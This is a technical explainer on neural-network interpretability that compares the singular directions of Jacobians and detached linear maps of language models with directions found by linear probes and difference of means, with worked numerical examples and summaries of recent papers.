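# Singular directions of local linear maps compared with linear probe directions

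## Two ways to find a direction in a neural network

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. At each stage of its computation, a network holds a long vector of numbers, and movement along one direction in the space of such vectors can correspond to something recognisable, such as the year a person was born. Much of interpretability research consists of finding these directions, and two common methods are linear probes and singular value decomposition. To train a linear probe, a researcher picks a concept, labels examples of it and fits the direction that best predicts the labels. To use singular value decomposition, a researcher represents the network's behaviour near one input as a matrix and ranks directions by how strongly the output responds to them, which requires no labels. The two methods sometimes find the same direction. When they don't, the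 probe may have found information that the output doesn't depend on, or the output may depend on something nobody has named.

### Activations, layers and the output

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as an embedding, a series of blocks and a readout. The embedding turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. Each block, or layer, turns these vectors into new ones of the same size, and the readout turns the last vector from the final block into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation, written *a* below. Its length *d* ranges from a few hundred numbers in small models to several thousand in larger ones.

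Each layer of a transformer, the architecture of current language models, adds two outputs to the activation it receives. One comes from an attention component, which moves information between token positions, and the other from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers add to this sum, directions at different depths are in one shared space, and it makes sense to compare them. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper on steering vectors, relies on this when it compares directions from layers 12 to 41 of Gemma-3 12B.

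The last step of the readout is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the final activation, which is usually normalised first.

Here, a direction is a vector v of length one. The dot product of v and the activation a is the activation's component along v, a number that varies with the input.

### The singular value decomposition

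Let f stand for everything the network does after a chosen layer, so that f(a) is the output that follows from the activation a. This function is not linear. For a small change δ, though,

f(a + δ) ≈ f(a) + Jδ,

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of each output number with respect to each activation number. A local linear map is any matrix that reproduces or approximates part of a network at one particular input, and the Jacobian is the usual choice. It describes changes only: J times a does not in general give back f(a). Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gets round this with a "detached" Jacobian, which holds gates, attention weights and normalisers at their current values.

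The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the matrix J as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the right singular vectors v₁, v₂, …, which are input directions at right angles to one another. The columns of U are the left singular vectors u₁, u₂, …, which are the corresponding output directions. Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Each σᵢ is a gain, because a unit step along vᵢ moves the output by σᵢ along uᵢ.

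It takes two lines to see why v₁ is the direction that the map amplifies most. Write any unit vector as v = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where the squares of the coefficients add up to one. Then

‖Jv‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …,

which is a weighted average of the squared gains. No weighted average can exceed its largest term, and this one reaches σ₁² when all the weight sits on v₁. The second right singular vector solves the same problem among directions at right angles to v₁, and so on down the list.

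The same formula gives the effect of a random direction, for which each cᵢ² is 1/d on average. If d is 1,000, with one gain of 10 and 999 gains of 0.1, a random direction has a typical gain of about 0.33, about a thirtieth of the largest. *JIVE* (2026), a paper on image generators, reports that random changes mostly failed to alter the final image in any meaningful way, because much of each random vector lay along right singular vectors with small gains.

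The SVD needs only a model and an input, but the researcher must choose what to treat as the output. This could be the scores of all tokens, the activation at the last layer, or a single number such as the score of one answer, and each gives a different J and different singular vectors. J also changes from input to input, whereas a probe has one direction for a whole dataset. *JLD* (2026) addresses this by averaging JᵀJ over many images and positions. The top k eigenvectors of the result span the k-dimensional subspace with the largest average squared response. Averaging J itself would be different because responses that point in opposite directions at different inputs would cancel.

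### The linear probe

A linear probe predicts a quantity y from an activation a as ŷ = wᵀa + b, with the weights w and the constant b fitted to labelled examples. The probe direction is w scaled to length one. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error, is the simplest fit for a numerical target. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to discourage large weights. Logistic regression is the usual choice for a yes-or-no concept.

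The difference of means takes less computation than logistic regression. It is the average activation of examples with the concept minus the average activation of examples without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this method, which depends only on the centres of the two groups, with logistic regression, which optimises classification over all the training examples. Logistic regression can therefore find a better dividing direction when the centres do not show where the groups separate best. Even though both methods are supervised, they can give different directions for the same concept.

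A linear probe direction is also a singular direction. The probe is a function of the activation, its Jacobian is the single row wᵀ, and the only right singular vector of that row with non-zero gain is the probe direction. Beaglehole and colleagues build on this kind of connection. They fit a nonlinear predictor to labels, average the outer products of its gradients, and take the top eigenvectors as concept directions. The main difference between the two approaches is therefore whether the function being decomposed is a predictor fitted to labels or the network's own later computation.

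A probe is fitted using labels (as few as 64 prompts per concept in the method of Beaglehole and colleagues) and a layer's activations, without using anything the network computes after that layer. High accuracy therefore shows that the concept is decodable, meaning predictable from the activations. A large singular value shows that a direction is sensitive, meaning that a small change along it changes the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) describe this as the difference between "what information is present" and what information is used.

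A network can also be sensitive to a direction that it does not use. If activations on real inputs never vary along that direction, it contributes nothing to the differences between outputs. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows with a two-dimensional counterexample that a direction chosen from averaged Jacobians can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the activations. It seems best to call a direction "used" only if the network is sensitive to it and real activations vary along it, so that removing it changes behaviour.

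### Interventions and sparse autoencoders

Ablation removes a direction v from the activation a to test whether the network's behaviour changes. It replaces a with a − (vᵀa)v, then continues the computation. A learned feature can be deleted in a similar way. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, the steering vector εv, to give a + εv. An interchange replaces the component of a along v with its value for another input, which keeps that component within its natural range.

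The size of a steering step is hard to interpret without knowing the average length of the model's activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives average lengths of about 1,577, 772 and 35 for models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, so a step of 30 is about 86% of the average length in the Llama model but about 2% in the Qwen model. The paper scales its steps to these lengths and compares them with random directions of the same size. This comparison matters because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network.

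Many of the directions that researchers test this way come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns, without labels, a dictionary with more directions than the activation has numbers, and it rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) writes the rebuilt activation as a constant vector plus a sum of terms zⱼfⱼ, where fⱼ is the j-th direction, called an SAE feature, and zⱼ, usually zero, is its strength on this input. An SAE returns directions without names, as the SVD does, but a standard SAE is fitted to reconstruct activations, so unlike with the SVD, nothing in its training guarantees that the output depends on a given feature.

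### Four possible results

Put decodability on one axis and use on the other, and a direction can fall into any of four cells.

A model may use the information that a probe decodes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed the language model Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. They tested each probe by interchange. For example, they took the prompt for someone born in the 1920s, replaced the component along the probe's direction with the one from someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. Without intervention, the mean squared error against the second person's decade was 13.7. Interchange along a ridge probe's direction cut it to 7.1. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which ignores decodability and learns a direction directly from the outcomes of interchanges, cut it to 6.4. The ridge direction lay 26.3° from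 the DAS direction. They chose the ridge penalty by its effect under intervention, so the probe had some help from causal information.

A probe may also decode a variable from a direction that the network does not use. On the same activations, an ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years more closely than the ridge probe did, yet interchange along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as without intervention. Its direction lay 84.7° from the DAS direction. Such a probe puts heavy weight on directions along which the activations hardly vary. Part of the close fit was overfitting, which an ordinary held-out test would have revealed, since the probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on unseen people. The second experiment used a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process whose visible symbols depend on a hidden state. There, a held-out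 test would not have revealed the problem, because the least-squares probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on unseen sequences, yet its direction still had virtually no effect on the output.

These experiments test whether a model uses a particular direction, not whether it uses the concept. Llama-2-7B does use birth year, but along a different direction from the one the least-squares probe finds.

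A network may use a direction that has no label. In the neutrino model that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues studied, one axis with no simple physical name dominates the sensitivity of the predicted direction of travel. In an image model fine-tuned to count objects, Huang and Chang found that swapping the middle-layer activation at one object's position between two images flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered the count only poorly there. Their swaps replaced whole activations, so they show which position in the image influences the count but not which direction carries that influence. An unlabelled direction may have no human meaning, or nobody may have tried the right concept for it yet.

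For any one concept and any one output, most directions are probably in the remaining cell, neither decodable nor used. Of the 4,096 principal components of the Llama activations (the perpendicular axes along which the data vary, ordered by variance), 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Some of those axes surely matter for other concepts. Whether a direction is used likewise depends on the output. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found features that had no effect on one output of their model but influenced another.

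### Measuring a match

The simplest measure of alignment between two directions is the absolute cosine, |vᵀw|, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they lie on the same line. The absolute value is needed because the SVD can return either v₁ or −v₁. The two vectors must also come from the same side of the map, so a probe on J's input activations should be compared with the right singular vectors, and a probe on its output activations with the left ones.

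Two random directions in a d-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular when d is large. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives that their cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d. For large d the cosine is approximately normally distributed, so its expected absolute value is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.05 for d = 256 and 0.012 for d = 4,096. In three dimensions the average is 0.5, so intuition from drawings is a poor guide to how large a cosine is for a language model.

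Two directions can be more closely aligned than chance predicts and still have little in common, however. The 84.7° between the least-squares probe and the DAS direction in Llama corresponds to a cosine of 0.09, almost six standard deviations above zero when d = 4,096. Yet less than 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other, and the intervention showed that this overlap was of little use. Searching over many candidates also raises the cosine expected by chance. The best match between a random direction and all 4,096 right singular vectors will have a cosine of about 0.06.

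Real activations do not fill their space evenly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions in activations of length 8,192. Two directions drawn at random from a 100-dimensional subspace have an expected absolute cosine of 0.08, compared with 0.009 in the full space, so some directions may look similar only because they lie in the same small subspace. Two probes can also classify alike despite a low cosine if they differ mainly along dimensions where the activations barely vary. The paper therefore weights the cosine by the covariance of the data. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred from one domain to another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

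Comparing a probe direction with a single singular vector is misleading when singular values are nearly equal. If σ₁ = σ₂, every unit vector in the plane of v₁ and v₂ has the same gain, so the choice of v₁ within that plane is arbitrary. If they are nearly equal, a small change to the map can rotate v₁ substantially. For example, if a map has gains of 10 and 9.9 along two perpendicular axes, adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries of its matrix turns v₁ by about 32°. With gains of 10 and 5, the same change turns it by about 1°. Ostrow and colleagues state the general condition that singular directions are stable when the change is small compared with the gaps between singular values. A probe direction could therefore be far from v₁ and still lie entirely in the plane that the output responds to most.

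The remedy is to compare subspaces. For a single probe direction in a d-dimensional space, the overlap is the share of its squared length that lies in the span of the top k singular vectors, which averages k/d for a random direction. For two subspaces, the overlap is measured with principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and each later angle is found the same way among vectors orthogonal to those already chosen. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) proves that the average squared cosine of these angles is r/d for random r-dimensional subspaces, so two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream overlap by 0.0024. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. *Flag Varieties* (2026) measures a chance baseline of 0.083 for GPT-2 small and 0.031 for Llama-3.2-1B, and cautions that such a baseline corrects only for dimension,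 so training on some simpler task might also produce overlap above it.

Directions can also be compared by their effects on the output instead of their geometry. One way to do this that takes little compute is to use the Jacobian. For a probe direction w of length one, ‖Jw‖ is the output's response to a small step along w, and dividing it by σ₁ gives that response as a fraction of the largest possible. By the formula for ‖Jv‖² above, this ratio weights each cosine between w and a singular vector by that vector's gain, so it does not matter how w splits between two directions with equal gains. The ratio holds only for small steps at one input, and it measures how far the output moves, not whether it moves towards the right answer. Interchange with a known correct answer, as in the birth-year experiment, tests both at realistic step sizes, but it again needs labels.

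## A worked example of agreement and disagreement

A network with three activation numbers and two outputs can illustrate most of the ways a probe and an SVD agree or differ. Suppose everything after some layer acts as a matrix J with rows (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). One output is five times the activation's component on axis 2, the other equals its component on axis 3, and neither depends on axis 1. Because the rows are perpendicular, we can read the SVD directly from J: v₁ is axis 2 with gain 5, v₂ is axis 3 with gain 1, and v₃ is axis 1 with gain 0.

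Suppose a researcher has labels for two concepts, formality and sentiment. Formal and informal texts differ only on axis 1, positive and negative texts differ only on axis 3, and the remaining variation is independent and equal on all axes. A probe for formality returns axis 1. The probe may be very accurate, but ablating axis 1 leaves both outputs unchanged, so formality is decodable but unused. A probe for sentiment returns axis 3, which has a cosine of 1 with v₂. Axis 2 is also used, since it has the largest gain and real activations vary along it, but it has no label and neither probe points to it.

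Even in this example, the cosine between a probe and a singular vector can mislead if it is reported without the vector's gain. The sentiment probe has a cosine of 0 with the top singular vector, although one of the two outputs depends only on axis 3. The formality probe has a cosine of 1 with a right singular vector, but that vector's gain is zero.

### Correlated noise

The match for sentiment relied on independent noise. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations of positive and negative texts, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, the matrix of variances and covariances among texts with the same label. The probe direction is

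w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

This is the Fisher discriminant, which maximises the gap between the two groups' mean scores relative to the spread of scores within each group. Setting the derivative of that ratio to zero gives Σw ∝ μ₊ − μ₋. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that no classifier can beat it when both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, and that logistic regression converges to the same direction as the amount of data grows without limit. With fewer examples than dimensions, a logistic probe instead tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the groups as its penalty shrinks to zero.

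If every axis has a within-class variance of 1, and axes 1 and 3 have a covariance of 0.8, the probe direction becomes proportional to (−0.8, 0, 1) and its cosine with axis 3 falls to 0.78. The means have not changed, so their difference still lies on axis 3.

The probe tilts because axis 1 carries much of the same noise as axis 3, so subtracting 0.8 of axis 1 cancels part of it. The standard deviation of the score drops from 1 to 0.6, while the gap between the means stays the same. If the means are two units apart, a threshold on axis 3 alone classifies 84% of texts correctly, and a threshold on the tilted score classifies 95%. None of this affects J. A unit step along the probe direction moves the sentiment-dependent output by 0.78, and the part of the step along axis 1 contributes nothing to that change.

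Unequal variances increase the tilt. If the standard deviation on axis 1 is 0.2 and the correlation is still 0.8, the probe direction becomes (−4, 0, 1) and the cosine is only 0.24. The least-squares probe of Emneby and colleagues had the same weakness.

A penalty on large weights reduces the tilt. In the equal-variance example, replacing Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix, changes the probe direction to (−0.4, 0, 1) at λ = 1, with a cosine of 0.93. At λ = 10 the cosine is above 0.99. As λ grows, the probe direction approaches the direction of the difference of means.

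### Writing and reading directions

The probe and the difference of means disagree here because they estimate different directions. The difference of means estimates the concept's writing direction, which is the direction the activation moves when the concept becomes stronger. The probe estimates the concept's reading direction, whose dot product with the activation recovers the concept's strength.

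The distinction comes from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls the writing direction a pattern and the reading direction a filter. In its simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus a distractor, such as a heartbeat, and the other records only the distractor. The signal's pattern is (1, 0), since the signal appears only in the first channel. Its filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second channel from the first removes the distractor. The filter has equally large weights on both channels, so a surgeon who took large weights as a sign of where the signal comes from could cut in the wrong place. In another example, a channel with no information about the label gets twice the weight of the channel that has all the information.

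*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) applies the same idea to image networks, calling the directions "encoding" and "decoding". If an activation is αs + βd, where s carries the concept and d carries something else, a reading direction w recovers α when wᵀs = 1 and wᵀd = 0. So w cannot be parallel to s unless s and d are perpendicular. The paper uses the decoding direction to locate a concept in an image and the encoding direction to test how strengthening the concept affects the prediction.

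It is easy to convert a reading direction into a writing direction. Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a single score, the pattern is proportional to the filter multiplied by the covariance of the data. Multiplying (−0.8, 0, 1) by Σ gives (0, 0, 0.36), which is back on axis 3. (The covariance of all the activations, across both labels, gives the same direction.)

A linear probe estimates a reading direction, and a difference of means estimates a writing direction. Each row of J is a reading direction built into the network, because its dot product with a change in the activation gives the change in one output. The right singular vectors with non-zero gain are combinations of these rows, so they are also reading directions.

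With correlated noise, the difference of means matched a singular vector better than the probe did, only because the example fixed the row for sentiment at (0, 0, 1), which makes no correction for noise. If training had made that output predict sentiment as accurately as possible, the row would have been proportional to (−0.8, 0, 1). The probe would then match v₂ exactly, and the difference of means would have a cosine of 0.78 with it. Which of the two lies closer to a singular vector depends on how far the network's later layers correct for noise, which has to be measured.

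Sadeghi and Becker provide some indirect evidence. They varied λ to produce directions between the covariance-corrected probe and the difference of means in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested each direction as a probe and as a steering vector, with step sizes chosen so that every direction changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, probing worked best with λ near the average within-class variance. At that setting, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. When used to steer for truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference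 for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did.

They could also predict where steering would work best by assuming that only the component of a push along the difference of means has any effect. This suggests that the later layers of these models don't make the same noise correction as the probe. However, they estimated Σ from fewer examples than dimensions, so some of the probe's tilt may be estimation error. In one control that used the same text format for probing and steering, a direction near the best truthfulness probe steered Gemma 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means. They also did not compute any Jacobians, so the link to singular vectors is an inference.

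*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls this kind of mismatch a "predict/control discrepancy" and lists several earlier reports of it. Adding a positive multiple of w to the activation and checking the probe's score cannot detect the mismatch, because the score always rises, even if every later layer has zero gain along w. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the relation between adding w and the probe's score to connect reading and intervention.

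### When the difference of means is the worse estimate

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared both estimates with a known writing direction. They added concepts to images, for example by printing timestamps on some photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how each image's activation changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, and for all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the recorded change, while the classifier's weights better separated images with the concept from those without it. The benchmark favors the difference of means because both are computed from displacements between images with and without the concept, but a writing direction should capture those displacements.

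In ordinary labelled data, examples with a concept usually differ from examples without it in other ways too. Suppose that positive texts are also more formal, so that the difference of means is (0.8, 0, 1), and keep the covariance of 0.8 between axes 1 and 3. The difference of means now has a cosine of 0.78 with axis 3, while the probe direction, Σ⁻¹ times that vector, lies exactly along axis 3. This reverses which estimate is closer to the axis. The probe gives no weight to formality because formality differs between the groups only as much as its correlation with axis 3 would predict.

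The exact cancellation results from the numbers chosen for the example, and real probes often pick up correlated concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained a probe on an image network for each of 148 kinds of object. For each object, they then trained a second probe to pick out images that lacked the object but that the first probe had wrongly flagged. Although the second probe's training images did not contain the object, it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first probe. The average cosine between the two probes was 0.62. Much of what an accurate "horse" probe detects may therefore be grass and fences, so its match with a singular vector would not establish that the output depends on horses.

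### Overlapping reading directions

The rows of J were perpendicular in every version above. In a two-dimensional example where J has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the rows are 45° apart. Two probes that match these rows perfectly cannot both match singular vectors, because singular vectors are always perpendicular. Each singular vector is instead a combination of the two rows. The top one is (0.85, 0.53), with cosines of 0.85 and 0.97 to the two rows, and the other is (−0.53, 0.85), with cosines of 0.53 (ignoring the sign) and 0.23.

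The remedy is again to compare subspaces, because both rows lie entirely in the span of the two singular vectors. (In two dimensions everything does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions it would be a real finding.)

Because the rows overlap, the direction for reading an output inside the network also differs from the direction for changing only that output. A step along the first row, (1, 0), raises both outputs by 1. A step of (1, −1) raises only the first output, and a step of (0, 1) raises only the second. These steps are the columns of J⁻¹, which agrees with Haufe and colleagues' result that inverting the matrix of filters gives the patterns when there are as many filters as dimensions. Changing one output without the other requires a step along one of these columns, rather than along a row of J or a singular vector.

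### Units and spread

If we measure axis 2 of the original map in units a tenth the size, every value on it becomes ten times larger and its gain falls from 5 to 0.5. Axis 3, with a gain of 1, then becomes the top singular vector, even though the network computes the same function. This can also happen in a trained network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and otherwise pass the input through. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output.

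If a row has weights on several axes, rescaling can rotate the singular vector as well as reorder the list. For a single row (1, 1), v₁ lies at 45° to both axes. Rescaling axis 1 tenfold changes the row to (0.1, 1), and v₁ then lies 6° from axis 2.

A change of units that multiplies the values on one axis by k also multiplies a writing direction's component on that axis by k, but it divides a reading direction's component by k, so their dot product stays the same. Sadeghi and Becker used the general form of this rule to carry directions between models. They sent steering vectors forward through a fitted linear map and probes through the transpose of the reverse map, and found that each kind transferred well only under its own rule. Rescaling all axes equally is less of a problem, because it changes every gain by the same factor and so preserves their order. But it does make raw gains incomparable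 across models, because their activations differ so much in length.

Gain also doesn't measure how much real activations vary. Suppose axis 2 has a gain of 5 but its values have a standard deviation of 0.01, while axis 3 has a gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Axis 2 then produces a standard deviation of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 in the outputs, and axis 3 produces 1. Axis 2 is the top singular vector, but it accounts for only about 0.25% of the variance in the outputs because the activations barely vary along the direction to which the map is most sensitive.

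Multiplying gain by spread also fixes the problem with units. With axis 2 in the smaller units, the gain is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the product is still 0.05. For correlated axes, the equivalent is the SVD of JC^½, where C is the covariance of all the activations. Its gains measure the change in output per standard deviation of activation. In the matching coordinates, C^−½a, the probe and the difference of means become the same vector, because each includes half of the correction for covariance. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes related work by Park and colleagues, who unify several definitions of a linear representation by choosing a suitable inner product.

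The covariance-weighted cosine from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is the ordinary cosine between two probes in the C^−½a coordinates. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested it more widely, across three models and three families of tasks. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in how well probes transferred, whereas the plain cosine explained as little as 6%.

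A small spread can still hide rare events. If the value on axis 2 is 1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 0 for all the others, its standard deviation is 0.01, as above, but on that one prompt it moves the output by 5. A ranking by gain times spread would put this axis near the bottom, where someone looking for rare but serious behaviour could miss it. It seems sensible to report gain and spread separately as well as their product.

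### Several inputs

J can also differ between inputs. Suppose one prompt asks for a word that fits the tone of a text and has the map (1, 0), while another asks for a word that clashes with the tone and has the map (−1, 0). The average of these maps is (0, 0), which has no sensitive directions. The average of JᵀJ has an entry of 1 for axis 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it keeps the direction and loses only the sign of the effect. A probe for tone would match this direction, but the average of J has no direction to compare it with.

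A linear probe for the network's output, as opposed to the tone of the text, would suffer the same cancellation. For Gaussian activations, a result called Stein's lemma makes this exact: least-squares regression of an output on the activations gives that output's average gradient, which is its row in the average of J. (The theory of averaged Jacobians by Ostrow and colleagues goes much further.)

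Averaging JᵀJ has its own weakness, because squaring the gains can let one unusual input determine the top direction. If 99 inputs have the map (0, 1) and one has the map (10, 0), the average is 1.00 for axis 1 and 0.99 for axis 2, so axis 1 becomes the top direction.

### When the directions must agree

The right singular vectors of J are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, so a probe direction w is one of them exactly when JᵀJw = σ²w, and the output depends on w only if σ > 0. This holds if one output is the best linear score for the concept, so that its row of J is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), and that row is perpendicular to all the others. That output's gain must also differ from every other gain, or the SVD could return a different direction with the same gain.

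The difference of means also agrees only if it is an eigenvector of Σ. The simplest case is equal and uncorrelated noise on every axis. Haufe and colleagues give uncorrelated channels as the condition under which filter weights can be used in place of patterns, but the two are exactly proportional only if the channels with non-zero weights also have equal variances.

Trained networks are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, although some theorems give conditions for alignment in attention heads. A researcher can remove the requirement of perpendicular rows by choosing a single number as the output, such as the score of "positive" minus the score of "negative". J then has one row, and the comparison is whether the network's gradient points the same way as the probe. However, choosing that number requires a label, so the SVD is no longer label-free.

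## Language models written as one linear map per input

The worked example started from a known matrix, but for a language model a researcher has to compute the matrix first. The ordinary Jacobian describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input, so its singular vectors don't show how the network produced the output. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, instead computes the detached Jacobian, which reproduces the whole output. The two Jacobians can have quite different singular vectors.

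### Bias-free image denoisers

The method comes from networks that remove noise from photographs. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) set out to fix denoisers that failed at noise levels outside their training range. At any image y, a network of linear layers and ReLU units computes f(y) = Jy + b, where b is the combined effect of the additive constants in its layers. Outside the training range, b became much larger. When they removed every additive constant, the networks worked well at noise levels far beyond those used in training.

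The change also made the networks easier to analyse. Without additive constants, doubling the image doubles the output, because no ReLU unit switches on or off. More generally, f(αy) = αf(y) for any α ≥ 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to α at α = 1 gives

Jy = f(y),

so the ordinary Jacobian reproduces the whole output.

Mohan and colleagues then computed the SVD of J for ten noisy images and found that most singular values were close to zero. Left singular vectors with larger singular values showed features of the clean image, while those with values near zero looked like unstructured noise. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for the best possible denoiser, J equals the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by the noise variance. That matrix is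 symmetric, so its left and right singular vectors can be the same, and its high-gain directions are those along which the clean image is still uncertain.

For these denoisers, one matrix describes both how the network forms its output and how it responds to small changes in the input. Each singular vector is also an image, so a researcher can interpret it by looking at it. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the same rule throughout a more modern architecture. A language model has no single matrix that describes both its output and its response to small changes, and its singular vectors can't be interpreted by looking at them.

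### Holding the nonlinear factors fixed

Many open-weight language models have no additive constants in their linear layers either, but their normalisers, gates and attention still keep the output from being proportional to the input. Golden observes that each of these operations multiplies a linear function of the input by a factor that also depends on the input. The operation becomes linear when that factor is held fixed at its value for the current input.

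1. A normaliser divides an activation by a measure of its size. Golden holds the divisor fixed.
2. A gated activation function such as Swish computes x·sigmoid(x). Golden holds sigmoid(x) fixed. In the SwiGLU layers of Llama 3, which multiply Swish(Wx) by a second projection Zx, he holds all of Swish(Wx) and leaves Zx free.
3. Attention computes a weighted sum of vectors W_V xᵢ, one for each token position, with weights that depend on the whole prompt. Golden holds the weights fixed.

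In software, this means detaching the held values so that the program treats them as constants when it takes derivatives. Detaching them doesn't change the model's prediction. Golden traces the detached normaliser to the code of Mohan and colleagues, and the frozen attention weights to earlier work on small transformers without MLPs.

The rest of the model is then a chain of linear operations. Its Jacobian with respect to the embedding xᵢ of token i is a matrix Jᵢ⁺, and the output is

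y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ.

Here y is the final activation after normalisation. In Llama 3.2 3B, each Jᵢ⁺ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. Every matrix depends on the whole prompt through the held values, so the tokens do not contribute independently, and replacing one token can change all the matrices.

### Composition and sensitivity

The gated function x·sigmoid(x) shows how the detached and ordinary Jacobians differ. At x = 1, its value is 0.731. The detached slope is sigmoid(1) = 0.731, and multiplying it by x reproduces the output. The true derivative is 0.928 because it also includes the increase in sigmoid(x) as x rises, so multiplying it by x gives too large a value. However, the derivative is better at predicting changes in the output. If x rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094, while the derivative predicts 0.093 and the detached slope predicts 0.073.

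The slopes can have opposite signs. At x = −2, the detached slope is 0.119 but the derivative is −0.091, so a small increase in x lowers the output.

The two Jacobians of a normaliser can have different singular vectors. Suppose a normaliser divides an activation by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The detached Jacobian divides every direction by 5, a gain of 0.2. The ordinary Jacobian has the same gain perpendicular to the activation, but zero gain along (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the output, because lengthening the activation doesn't change the normalised result.

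The singular vectors of the detached map therefore describe how this output was composed from the input, while those of the ordinary Jacobian describe how the output would respond to a small change in the input. A direction can have a large gain in the detached map without the output being sensitive to small changes along it.

The detached map can also miss directions that a model uses. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, with x₁ acting as a gate, and the input is (2, 3). Holding x₁ fixed gives the row (0, 2), which reproduces the output of 6 but has no gain on axis 1. A probe for x₁ would have a cosine of zero with the top singular vector of this map, even though setting x₁ to zero would make the output zero. The ordinary Jacobian is (3, 2), which has nonzero entries for both inputs. In a transformer, the detached map would similarly miss information that only determines the attention weights or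 a gate's value.

Holding x₂ fixed instead gives (3, 0), which also reproduces 6 exactly, but its top singular vector is perpendicular to that of the first map. A similar choice arises in SwiGLU layers, where a researcher could hold Zx and the sigmoid fixed and leave Wx free. Since either choice reconstructs the output exactly, exactness is not a basis for choosing which factor to hold fixed.

Reproducing the output at one input constrains a matrix very little. For any non-zero input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to y but uses nothing about the network except its output. Its only singular vectors with a non-zero singular value are x and y, each scaled to length one. The case for the detached Jacobian therefore rests more on its construction from the network's own weights and the values held fixed than on how precisely it reproduces the output.

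### Precision and rank

In the preprint, Golden reports relative reconstruction errors of about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers. In the final version, the error is below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers. Because the error shrinks this way as numerical precision increases, it is almost certainly rounding error. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. Golden demonstrates the method on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters in the main results.

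Computing the full map takes about 10 seconds for an eight-token prompt on Llama 3.2 3B. For longer prompts, Golden uses an iterative method that finds only the leading singular vectors. It can find the top 16 for prompts of up to 100 tokens, but the reconstruction is less precise.

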